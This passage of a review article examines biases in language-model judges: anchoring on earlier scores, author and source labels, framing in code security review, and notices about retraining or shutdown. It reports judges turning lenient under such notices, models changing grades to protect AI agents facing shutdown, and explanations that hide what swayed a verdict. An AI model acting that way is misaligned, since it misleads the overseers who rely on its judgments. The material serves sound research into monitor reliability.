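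The first digit is also a coarse measure. GPT-4.1's average of 4.36 means it gave scores with decimals, and a move from 4.2 to 4.5 would leave the first digit unchanged. In another part of the same study, however, GPT-4.1's score on a summarisation task rose by 0.267 for each additional point in the prior score. A straight-line fit puts the new score at about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after 3.9, compared with 4.25 with no metadata. On this task, a prior score just below the pass mark barely lowered the new score and a very low one lowered it a lot, which is the pattern ordinary anchoring would produce.

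### Old labels on messages with known answers

The study's other experiment used data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each of 441 messages as compliant, "drifting" or "shaft" (prohibited content). An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had been right on 219 of them and wrong on 222.

GPT-4.1 rejudged the 222 messages that the first model had mislabeled. Without the old label, it corrected 48 of them (21.62%), and adding only a revision notice made almost no difference. When the prompt included the old, wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 25 (11.26%) and repeated the old mistake 81.53% of the time. It had made the same mistake 65.77% of the time without seeing the label, so the two models already shared many errors.

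The researchers gave a wrong label to each of the 219 messages that the older classifier had got right, and presented that label as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. The model switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 messages it had judged correctly with no label shown. Ordinary variation between calls may account for a few of those 17. The total number of verdicts matching the wrong label, which is less affected by such variation, rose from 25 to 41.

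All 219 of these messages were drifting or prohibited, so the wrong label was either "compliant" or the other non-compliant category. The published results combine the two, so they don't show how often an old label made the judge clear a message it should have stopped. Still, the results show that anchoring affects categories as well as numerical scores.

Both halves of this experiment supplied only wrong labels, while a working system would supply a mix of right and wrong ones. GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of the 222 errors when it saw the old labels. Overall accuracy would not fall if seeing the right labels led it to correct at least 23 of the 52 messages in the other group that it got wrong on its own, but nobody tested this. Even if accuracy held up, the second judge would be less useful as an independent check, because its errors would follow the first judge's more closely.

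### High scores and favourable reviews

Researchers have also put favourable verdicts in the judge's context outside revision loops, with mixed results. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had language models review 98 health research papers that specialists had rated from 1 to 4. They included in the prompt a score, supposedly from another model that had screened the paper, and instructed the judge to treat it as a prior and depart from it only on substantial evidence.

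The researchers supplied each of the four possible scores in turn. The judge in the main test was Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores had hardly changed in the revision-loop experiment. Here, its final scores correlated with the supplied ones at 0.32 and matched them 32% of the time. The instruction to use the supplied score may explain why it reacted more in this test.

When the supplied score was the specialists' own rating, the judge corrected 31 of the 68 scores it had set too low and 38 of the 82 it had set too high. That is 46% in each direction, which suggests that a high anchor can raise a score about as easily as a low one can reduce it. But the judge also changed 51 of the 144 scores it had got right, even though the supplied score was correct, so much of the movement in both directions was probably noise. The result was clearer for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, which corrected 76 of 106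 wrong scores and changed 16 of 188 right ones.

An accurate earlier score can therefore improve a judge, at least when the prompt explains how to use it. The improvement did not depend on finding the flaws the specialists had found. When the smaller model correctly lowered its score, its reviews still covered the specialists' criticisms poorly. Across all the models, coverage averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 in reviews where the score was correctly lowered, compared with 0.20 where it stayed too high. Most of the papers deserved about a 3, so the study provides little evidence about whether a top earlier score would lead a judge to rate very bad work highly.

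Reported opinions can affect a judge differently from earlier scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) attached notes about earlier reviewers to answers from nine benchmarks and left the answers unchanged. A note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The favourable version, "92% of reviewers found this helpful", also lowered them, by about 0.46 points. The average score without a note was 5.84, so scores had room to rise. It is unclear why praise would lower a score. A claim that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised scores by about 0.8 points.

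One deployed system graded too leniently, although anchoring may not be the cause. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an oral-style exam in which GPT-5.2 assessed students turn by turn and based the final grade on that running assessment. Claude Fable 5 then graded 40 of the transcripts from scratch. Its grade matched the original exactly only 35% of the time, and the original grader had given the top grade too readily. The difference remained when GPT-5.2 itself regraded the full transcripts, so it came from the grading method rather than the choice of model. The researchers think the turn-by-turn grader gave too much credit for answers that students produced only after detailed follow-up questions. An early favourable assessment might also have carried forward, but the audit was not designed to separate the two explanations.

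Other verdicts or answers in a judge's prompt can also influence its decision. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) analysed 50 papers and found that when GPT-4o summarised several reviews of a paper into one decision, the first reviewer's score had a weight of 0.255, compared with 0.193 for human committees.

Highly rated items can also lower the scores of the items that follow them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked models to rate how relevant a batch of documents was to a search query. The later documents were the same in each comparison, and the earlier ones were either highly relevant or irrelevant. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the later documents lower scores after highly relevant ones. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest the effect slightly reversed. If monitors behave like the first three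 models, they could rate a subtler attack as less serious when it follows blatant ones in the same batch.

The same surrounding answers may raise one judge's ratings and lower another's. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated the same answer with other models' answers visible. Mistral-7B rated it higher when those answers were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while other judges did the reverse. A test on one judge therefore can't predict the direction of this effect in another.

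### Where anchoring arises inside a model

Research on how anchoring works inside models began with factual questions, such as the weight of a pelican, asked after an irrelevant or suggestive number, called the anchor. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models this way and found clear anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that anchors shifted answer probabilities in six open models, by widely varying amounts.

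Huang and colleagues then looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text through 32 successive layers. They used *activation patching*, which involves running the model normally, running it again on a corrupted input, and then restoring the original internal values for one word at one layer. If the original answer returns, those values mattered. On ten questions, the values at the anchor words mattered only before the middle layers, and the researchers concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect. That conclusion may be too strong, because by the middle layers the model could have passed the number's influence on to later words, where a test at the anchor's position would not detect it.

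*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) supported the early location for Llama but not for Qwen. The researchers used 100 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a number. Their control replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, which is close to the control missing from the revision-loop experiment. In all four models tested, low numbers pulled answers down and high numbers pulled them up. The researchers then ranked the connections between each model's components by how much they contributed to this shift. The important connections were mostly in the earlier layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

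Within a model, about two-thirds of the top-ranked connections for high anchors were also top-ranked for low anchors, and connections selected using low anchors accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well as those selected using high anchors. This is some reason to expect a judge swayed by low scores to be swayed by high ones too. However, choosing among numerical answers is simpler than grading an essay, and Llama-3.1-8B's reaction to favourable reviews shows that the expectation can fail. Post-training changed which connections mattered most, so a fix developed on a base model might not work on the assistant built from it.

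To study the mechanism in judges themselves, Xu and colleagues recorded a judge's internal values at the last token of the prompt, just before it gives its score, and calculated how those values changed when a cue had shifted the score by at least two points. Adding this change to the values for a clean input reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the values for a biased input brought the score close to normal. A random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The change calculated for a different kind of cue worked less than half as well, so different cues, such as negative reviews and claims about the author, seem to act partly through separate mechanisms.

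In these judges the effect became more distinct in later layers, and for negative reviews in Llama-3.1-8B it was clearest at layer 31, close to the output. This is compatible with the earlier finding for the same model, because Huang and colleagues looked at the words that carry the anchor, where its influence enters, while Xu and colleagues looked at where the model produces the score.

A simple classifier that reads the judge's internal values can also give some warning of a biased score. On three benchmarks not used in training, it predicted whether a negative cue would lower an answer's score by at least a point with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. The classifier needs access to the judge's internals, which a company using a closed model through an API does not have.

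## Statements about consequences and sources, and whether judges admit their influence

A judge's prompt may include an earlier score, which at least reflects someone's opinion of the item. It may also include statements about what will happen to a model that scores badly or who wrote the text, which reveal little about whether an answer is safe or a story is good. Researchers have tested whether such statements change verdicts, and whether a person could detect the change by reading the judge's own explanation.

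### A notice about what the score will cause

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 answers for *Context Over Content* and froze them before judging began. Two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, account for 1,200 of the answers, and MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions, accounts for the other 320. A quarter of the answers are correct and safe, a quarter are refusals, and a quarter are overtly harmful texts from existing datasets. The rest are labelled "incorrect", and on the safety benchmarks these are borderline. One describes how bleach and ammonia react to release a vapour but doesn't warn against mixing them.

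Three judges labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments in all. The baseline prompt was just "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three added a sentence about the evaluation and a sentence about its consequences. In one version, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. In another, they would be permanently shut down. In the third, models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

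The study's measure is the *verdict shift*, the share of answers flagged as unsafe with the notice minus the share flagged without it, in percentage points. A negative shift means that the judge became more lenient. These are the flag rates on HarmBench, leaving out refusals, which the judges almost never flagged:

| Judge | Answers | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
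| Qwen2.5-72B | Correct | 10.0% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| | Borderline | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| | Overtly harmful | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Correct | 9.4% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| | Borderline | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| | Overtly harmful | 73.5% | 69.8% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Correct | 14.0% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| | Borderline | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
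| | Overtly harmful | 86.7% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 81.3% |

Every notice made every judge flag fewer borderline answers. DeepSeek-R1's flag rate fell the most, from 33.1% to 23.3%, a relative drop of 30%. The paper's tables show that this fall came from the deployment notice. One passage attributes it to the shutdown warning, but that warning only reduced the rate to 30.8%.

Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, since wrongly passing a model would expose millions of people to it. They speculate that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation has high stakes. A simpler possibility is that judges favour the model under test, which benefits from a high score in all three versions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also included no notice of similar length that left out the consequence, so the opening words "IMPORTANT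 CONTEXT" or the mention of an audit may account for some of the change. Some newer models also change grades to protect whoever is being graded. Potter and colleagues found this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) when the models graded AI agents facing shutdown. A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found it for human employees facing dismissal.

### Threshold or discrimination

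Gupta and colleagues do not calculate d′ or c, but their published rates make it possible. Take Qwen2.5-72B on HarmBench under the shutdown warning, with the overtly harmful answers as the items it should flag and the correct answers as the items it should pass. The hit rate fell from 96.0% to 92.0% and the false alarm rate from 10.0% to 7.3%, so

d′ = 1.75 + 1.28 = 3.03 without the warning, and 1.41 + 1.45 = 2.86 with it

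c = −(1.75 − 1.28)/2 ≈ −0.23 without the warning, and −(1.41 − 1.45)/2 ≈ +0.02 with it

The warning therefore mostly raised the threshold, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and reduced discrimination only slightly. But this result depends on very few answers, since the judge flagged six fewer harmful answers and four fewer correct ones out of 150 in each group. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had also written the correct answers, so it was partly judging its own work.

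The shift did not recur on WildGuard, where the same judge flagged 89.3% of the harmful answers with or without the shutdown warning. It flagged one more correct answer with the warning, which moved c slightly the other way, from about 0.40 to 0.34. The shift also did not recur on HarmBench when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. DeepSeek-V3 flagged slightly more harmful answers and slightly fewer correct ones with the warning.

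This calculation has to leave out the borderline answers, where the biggest shifts occurred. Gupta and colleagues designed them so that a cautious judge would flag them and a lenient one could reasonably pass them. Nobody established which ones a judge should flag, so some of the flags that disappeared may have been false alarms.

### How strong the evidence for leniency is

Gupta and colleagues divide the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, notice, benchmark and type of answer. They report that 58 cells shifted toward leniency, and that chance would produce that many less than one time in a thousand. However, their count includes cells where the number of flags didn't change. In the published tables, 46 cells have fewer flags, 16 have more and 10 have the same number, so the count by their definition should be 56.

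The cells aren't independent. If they were, 46 with fewer flags against 16 with more would still be strong evidence. But the three notices share a single baseline run for each judge and type of answer, so if that run happened to flag a few answers too many, all three cells would show fewer flags. The pattern also comes almost entirely from one benchmark. On HarmBench, 30 cells had fewer flags and 3 had more, while on WildGuard the split was 16 to 13, about what chance would produce.

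The count leaves out MT-Bench, where some results went strongly in the opposite direction. All three judges flagged more refusals there under every notice. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 55.0% to 66.3% under the shutdown warning. Refusing to answer an ordinary question poses little danger, so the judges were presumably using "unsafe" to mean "bad", and the notices made them judge refusals more harshly.

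In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues apply McNemar's test to the five cells they describe as having the largest shifts. All five are falls, and the list omits DeepSeek-V3's 11.3-point rise on refusals, which is larger than four of them. Testing only cells chosen for their large shifts, without correcting for that choice, also makes chance results look significant.

At least one of the p-values is doubtful. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 59 of the 80 incorrect MT-Bench answers when given no notice and 49 when given the deployment notice. Even if every changed verdict went in the same direction, the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.002. The appendix reports a p-value below 0.001, which only a one-sided test could produce.

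These notices probably made three open-weight judges somewhat more lenient about borderline HarmBench answers. The study did not test the leading proprietary models or purpose-built safety filters.

### Labels for age, education and authorship

Labels on the text itself can have much larger effects, at least when a judge chooses between two answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. They added two invented labels after each pair, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)". The judge chose the better text and gave a brief reason. Then the researchers swapped the labels and asked again.

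They also call their measure a verdict shift, but it is a different quantity. It is how often the judge picks the first text when that text has the favoured label, minus how often it picks the same text when the labels are reversed. Because the two conditions push in opposite directions, the shift is likely to be larger than the effect of adding the labels to an unlabelled pair. Verdicts that change in opposite directions also cancel out. The results for stories were:

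| Judge | Shift toward "new" over "old" (points) | Reasons that mention the date | Shift toward "educated" over "uneducated" (points) | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

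Judges also preferred stories labelled as human-written to those labelled as written by a language model, by 7 to 45 points. On factual answers, GPT-4o favoured a human author over an unknown source by 7 points, and a human expert over an unknown source by 18. Gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points and the labels "Black" and "white" by at most 8, in no consistent direction. With only 100 pairs, shifts that small may well be noise.

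Some of these preferences are defensible. If the labels were true, an expert's answer to a science question would deserve some extra trust, and an answer from 1950 might be out of date. There is less reason to think a story is better because it was written in 2025. Yet the average shift, ignoring direction, was about 23 points on stories and 18 on factual answers. Labels may matter more when the judge has less to check, which would also fit the larger shifts on borderline answers in the safety experiment. These choices have no known right answers, so the study can't show whether the labels made judges less accurate. Researchers have tested author names and gain-or-loss wording on code with known flaws, where they can measure accuracy.

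*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) studied the author's nationality on a much larger scale. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short statements of opinion on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 1, giving 192,000 ratings in total. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with a stated author such as "a person", "a person from France" or one of the four models.

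When no author was given, the four models mostly agreed with one another's statements, with average ratings above 0.9. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered all four models' ratings. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.2 points out of 100 across all topics and 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. Whether the stated author was a person or a language model changed ratings by less than one point in either direction.

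A general dislike of Chinese authors would not explain these results. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person and slightly less with those attributed to an American. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 0.95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and mark down statements that don't fit. If so, the models were partly rating whether a statement suited its supposed author. Instructing the judge to assess only the text might reduce this kind of error, but the study did not test that.

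### Looking for the cue in the judge's own words

Companies often keep a judge's written reasons so that people can audit its decisions. Gupta and colleagues concluded that reading these reasons doesn't work as a way to find priming, because a judge doesn't always mention what swayed it. They searched the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before each verdict, and they report finding no mention of the three notices in 4,560 judgments made under them.

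The search used fixed words and phrases in five groups: retraining ("retrain", "fine-tun"), shutdown ("decommission", "permanently"), deployment ("millions of users", "production"), stakes in general ("consequence", "my score") and strategic caution ("I need to be careful"). A list like this misses paraphrases such as "this audit could take the model offline".

A count of exactly zero is also odd because words like "production" and "consequence" are common, and the judge was reasoning about hundreds of harmful requests, some of them about chemicals. A working search would likely have found a few accidental matches, such as a remark on the production of a drug. Finding none suggests that the search may not have worked as intended, for instance because it ran on text that did not include the reasoning. Planting a known phrase in a few transcripts would have tested this. The result tables also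 account for only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments, and on MT-Bench they cover only 9 to 13 of the 80 answers in each group shown.

Even if the search were perfect, the relevant figure would be how often DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentions the notice when the verdict changed. The notices changed only a small share of its verdicts, and the reasoning would not be expected to mention a notice that had no effect.

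In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, even the judges that the labels affected most also rarely mentioned them when judging stories, as the table shows. On factual answers, two judges mentioned them often. Qwen3-235B mentioned the education label in 76% of its reasons and the date in 57%, and Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 58% and 46%. The date still shifted their choices by 32 and 37 points, so the "never" in the paper's title is too strong. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's race in 46% of its reasons on factual answers, although swapping the race labels shifted its choices by only 3 points, so how often a judge mentions a label is a poor guide to how much the label affects it.

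Unlike DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, these reasons could not affect the choice, because the output format put the choice first. The prompt also asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which invites comments on the text rather than a list of everything that influenced the choice. The paper does not describe how the researchers decided whether a reason mentioned a label.

In Germani and Spitale's study, the judges' explanations sometimes cited the statement's source as a reason for the score. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0 was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, so anyone who read it would have seen the problem. These are selected examples, and they don't show how often the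 explanations cited the source.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether false labels change a judge's explanation even when they don't change the verdict. Five small open models compared two summaries with equivalent content, one labelled as a language model's work and the other as the output of an older extraction program. They report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are hard to believe because, on the paper's formula, (1 − cosine similarity)/2, they mean that the paired explanations had strongly negative similarity, which would be strange for two accounts of the same choice. The share of explanations closer in meaning to the favoured label than to the other one was highest for Mistral-7B, at about 43%, which is below the 50% one might expect if the labels had no effect.

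The soundest measurements come from decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail of an application at a time. The detail is part of the item being judged rather than its context, but the problem of finding it in the model's reasoning is the same. They looked only at pairs of applications where the decision changed, and used another language model to check whether the reasoning cited the detail as a factor rather than just repeating it from the application.

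The researchers also tested the checker, which had not been done for the keyword search. On 100 examples it agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and in most of its errors it reported a mention that the readers did not find. When the researchers instructed a model to be biased and to state the bias, the method classified the bias as stated in all 40 cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare the two to see that something else made the difference.

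Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, its responses often described such details as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues' method counts that as a mention, but the detail may still have influenced the decision. Auditors need to run a paired test whether or not a judge's reasoning mentions a cue.

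## Author names, task wording and earlier scan results in code security review

Researchers can check a verdict on code with a documented flaw, unlike a choice between two stories, so they can count the errors that context causes. Shahriar and colleagues did this with eight models, varying who had supposedly written the code, how the prompt worded the task, and what an earlier scan had supposedly found.

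### One function under thirteen prompts

The main test set comes from PrimeVul, a collection of real security fixes in C and C++ programs. It has 435 vulnerable functions and, as the harmless items, the fixed versions of the same functions. For Java and Python, the researchers used 1,242 and 970 vulnerable functions from a second collection, CleanVul. They had no harmless code in those languages, so they could measure changes in hits but not in false alarms.

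Five of the models have open weights (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three are commercial (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All are older than the leading models of late 2026. Each one acted as a security reviewer, answered yes or no, and explained its verdict in at most ten words. The prompt told it not to write anything before the answer. Besides a neutral prompt, there were twelve with added context:

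| Context | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author, security reputation | Principal security engineer, formerly at Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero | Newly hired junior developer |
| Author, other reputation | Long-time contributor whose patches make the code faster | First-time contributor whose earlier patch was rejected as inefficient |
| Framing, consequences | Approving safe code avoids delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach |
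| Framing, task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier result, verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked the code VULNERABLE |
| Earlier result, check | The code passed the pre-merge security checks | The code did not pass them |

Security researchers usually call the hit rate recall (R) and the false alarm rate the false positive rate (FPR). The study's two main measures are

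recall gap = R(alarming) − R(reassuring)

false-positive gap = FPR(alarming) − FPR(reassuring)

A positive gap means that the model flags more under the alarming version, and a negative one means that it responds in the opposite direction. These are the recall gaps on the C and C++ functions, in percentage points:

| Model | Author, security | Author, other | Consequences | Task | Earlier verdict | Earlier check |
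|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | +12.6 | +20.9 | +36.3 | +15.0 | +9.2 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +45.9 | +35.0 | +29.7 | +40.9 | +20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +17.5 | +19.8 | +22.0 | +25.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +21.6 | +11.2 | +25.5 | +30.4 | +27.7 | +9.7 |
| Mistral 3 | +23.5 | +25.5 | +29.7 | +26.0 | −9.4 | +21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +1.1 | +21.5 | +11.5 | −9.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +13.6 | +16.9 | +28.1 | +10.1 |
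| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | 0.0 | +19.9 | +5.6 | +4.3 | +7.8 |

Over all three languages, McNemar's test found 133 of the 144 gaps statistically significant. Setting the temperature to zero hardly changed the results.

Shahriar and colleagues compare kinds of context by dividing the absolute size of each recall gap by the model's recall under the neutral prompt. This measure of susceptibility averages 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for earlier results and 18.4% for authors. The division makes a model that flags little look more susceptible. DeepSeek's 19.8-point gap for consequences counts as 61%, because it caught only 32.6% of the flaws under the neutral prompt, while Llama 4's much larger gap counts as 40%. But the three kinds of context rank in the same order without the division, with average gaps on C and C++ of about 22, 16 and 14 points.

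### Two framings that act on opposite sides of neutral

All eight models flagged more under the alarming version of both framings. The sentence about avoiding delays cut the hit rate by 25.38 points from neutral on average, while the sentence about breaches barely changed it (−0.23). With the task wording, most of the difference came from the alarming version. Asking for violations raised the hit rate by 16.11 points, and asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by 3.51.

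Based on the published rates, false alarms also changed, falling by about 25 percentage points with the sentence about delays and rising by about 20 when the prompt asked for violations. Asking for violations therefore added more false alarms than hits.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with breaches, so a warning about breaches adds nothing. Keeping the pipeline moving, however, is a new reason to approve code. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

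The consequence sentences also describe different outcomes, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's example, in which lives saved and lives lost describe the same one. One sentence mentions the harm from false alarms and the other the harm from misses, so a reviewer who weighs these harms has some reason to adjust the threshold. The size of the adjustment is harder to defend. A delayed merge usually does much less harm than an exploited flaw, yet Llama 3.3's hit rate fell from 52.2% to 10.6% after one sentence about delays.

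### Authors and earlier results

For the two Llama models, DeepSeek and Mistral, naming the security engineer as the author lowered the hit rate by 7 to 18 points from neutral, while naming the junior developer raised it by only 3 to 6. The other pair of author descriptions had a larger effect on most of the open models, although neither mentions security. Telling Llama 3.3 that the author's earlier patch had been rejected as inefficient raised its hit rate from 52.2% to 85.3% and its false alarm rate from 49.4% to 79.9%.

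A supposedly reassuring description of the author can also make a model flag more code. Qwen3 Coder flagged 39.3% of the vulnerable functions under the neutral prompt and 63.7% when the prompt said that a productive long-time contributor had written them. Its false alarm rate rose by 25 points. The recall gap doesn't show this effect because it compares the two descriptions with each other, not with the neutral prompt.

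Earlier verdicts had large effects on some models. Llama 3.3 flagged 28.3% of vulnerable functions when the earlier verdict was SAFE and 69.2% when it was VULNERABLE. In the much smaller revision-loop test, by contrast, an earlier failing score hardly changed the scores for code.

Softer wording weakened the effect of reassuring cues more than that of alarming ones. In five of the models that respond in the expected direction, the word SAFE changed the hit rate by an average of 11.1 points from neutral, while the statement that the code had passed its checks changed it by 4.1. The two alarming versions each changed it by about 8 points. When the researchers put similar cues into forged pull-request details, most models missed many flaws they had previously caught, and instructions to ignore the details helped only some models.

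### Models that respond in the opposite direction

GPT-5.2's hit rate fell 9.03 points from neutral when code was marked VULNERABLE, but changed by only 0.25 points when it was marked SAFE. Shahriar and colleagues think the explicit label makes the model suspicious. For Mistral, the direction of the effect depended on the wording. It flagged code marked VULNERABLE less often than code marked SAFE, but flagged code that had failed its checks more often than code that had passed them. This reversal occurred in both Java and Python, so it is probably not chance, but nobody has explained it.

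GPT-5.2 also caught more flaws when the security engineer was the supposed author. The researchers think the expert's name led it to analyse the code more carefully. However, false alarms rose by 4.3 points while correct detections rose by 3.9, which counts against this explanation.

Claude's recall was nearly the same for the same two authors, but individual verdicts still changed. It caught 12 flaws only when the junior developer was the author and 15 others only when the security engineer was. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that two opposing effects cancel out. But the 27 changed verdicts are about 6% of the 435 functions, which may be no more than Claude's ordinary variation between calls.

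There is better evidence that author names affect Claude. Both names raised its hit rate by about 10 points from neutral and its false alarm rate by about 15. In Java, its hit rate was 9.7 points higher when the security engineer was the author, so the near-zero gap between the two names holds only for some of the code.

### Flaws that take reasoning to find

Some flaws have a recognisable surface form, such as copying data into a buffer without checking its length. Others, such as a division that fails only for certain inputs, require the reviewer to trace values or an object's lifetime through the function. Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common types of flaw into these groups and disagreed about only one.

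| Context | Average gap, flaws that need reasoning | Average gap, flaws with a recognisable pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Earlier result | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| Framing, task | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Framing, consequences | 25.7 | 24.8 |

Shahriar and colleagues explain the difference by how close the model is to its threshold for flagging code. A missing length check is strong evidence of a flaw, so a remark about the author rarely changes the verdict. The model is less certain about flaws that need reasoning, so even a weak influence in either direction can change its verdict. The sentence about delays apparently had a strong enough effect to make the model miss obvious flaws too.

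Signal detection theory supports this explanation. Under the neutral prompt, four of the models caught on average 90.8% of the flaws with recognisable patterns and 79.2% of those that need reasoning. If the threshold rose by half a standard deviation for both groups, the first rate would fall by about 11 points and the second by about 17. That is close to the difference observed for earlier results. Flaws that models already find less often will show larger changes when the threshold moves, so the context need not interfere with reasoning to produce this difference.

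Some of these types have as few as nine functions. With only nine, one changed verdict moves the gap by 11 points, so the exact ranking of types means little.

### The argument that only the threshold moves

Shahriar and colleagues argue that context changes how willing a model is to flag code but not its ability to find flaws. Their main evidence is that false alarms rise and fall with hits. They plotted the false-positive gap against the recall gap for all 48 combinations of model and context on PrimeVul. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.994 (95% interval 0.916 to 1.073), so each extra hit came with about one extra false alarm. The correlation is 0.965. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy found the argument convincing.

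The second piece of evidence is that models often name the wrong flaw when they switch to "vulnerable". GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral prompt and when the author was the junior developer, but flagged them when the author was the security engineer. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. One of the functions crashes the program if a file contains duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid), which the code does not have.

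Nine cases from one model is a small sample. The comparison also needs a baseline for how often GPT-5.2 names the right flaw when it flags code under the neutral prompt. It flagged 86% of the fixed functions under that prompt, so many of its hits on vulnerable code there may be just as poorly founded.

Shahriar and colleagues also use the false alarms to argue that the models are biased rather than making sensible use of extra information. They reason that if a warning led to closer inspection, harmless code would still pass. But a credible warning can also justify flagging code on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms, so the increase doesn't show that the response is irrational. The labels in this experiment were unrelated to whether the code was harmless, but the models had no information showing this.

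### Eight detectors with little discrimination to lose

A more serious problem with the volume-knob argument is that these models could barely tell vulnerable code from fixed code to begin with. Half of the test functions are vulnerable, so flagging at random would give a *precision* (the share of flags that are correct) of 50%. The models' precision stayed between 49% and 55% with the author and earlier-result contexts, and ranged from 45% to 61% under framing.

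The study's published rates under the neutral prompt also give d′ and c:

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Expected false alarms per extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 91.3% | 90.8% | 0.03 | −1.34 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.07 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 0.14 | +0.52 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39.3% | 38.2% | 0.03 | +0.29 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 3 | 81.6% | 83.1% | −0.06 | −0.93 | 0.95 |
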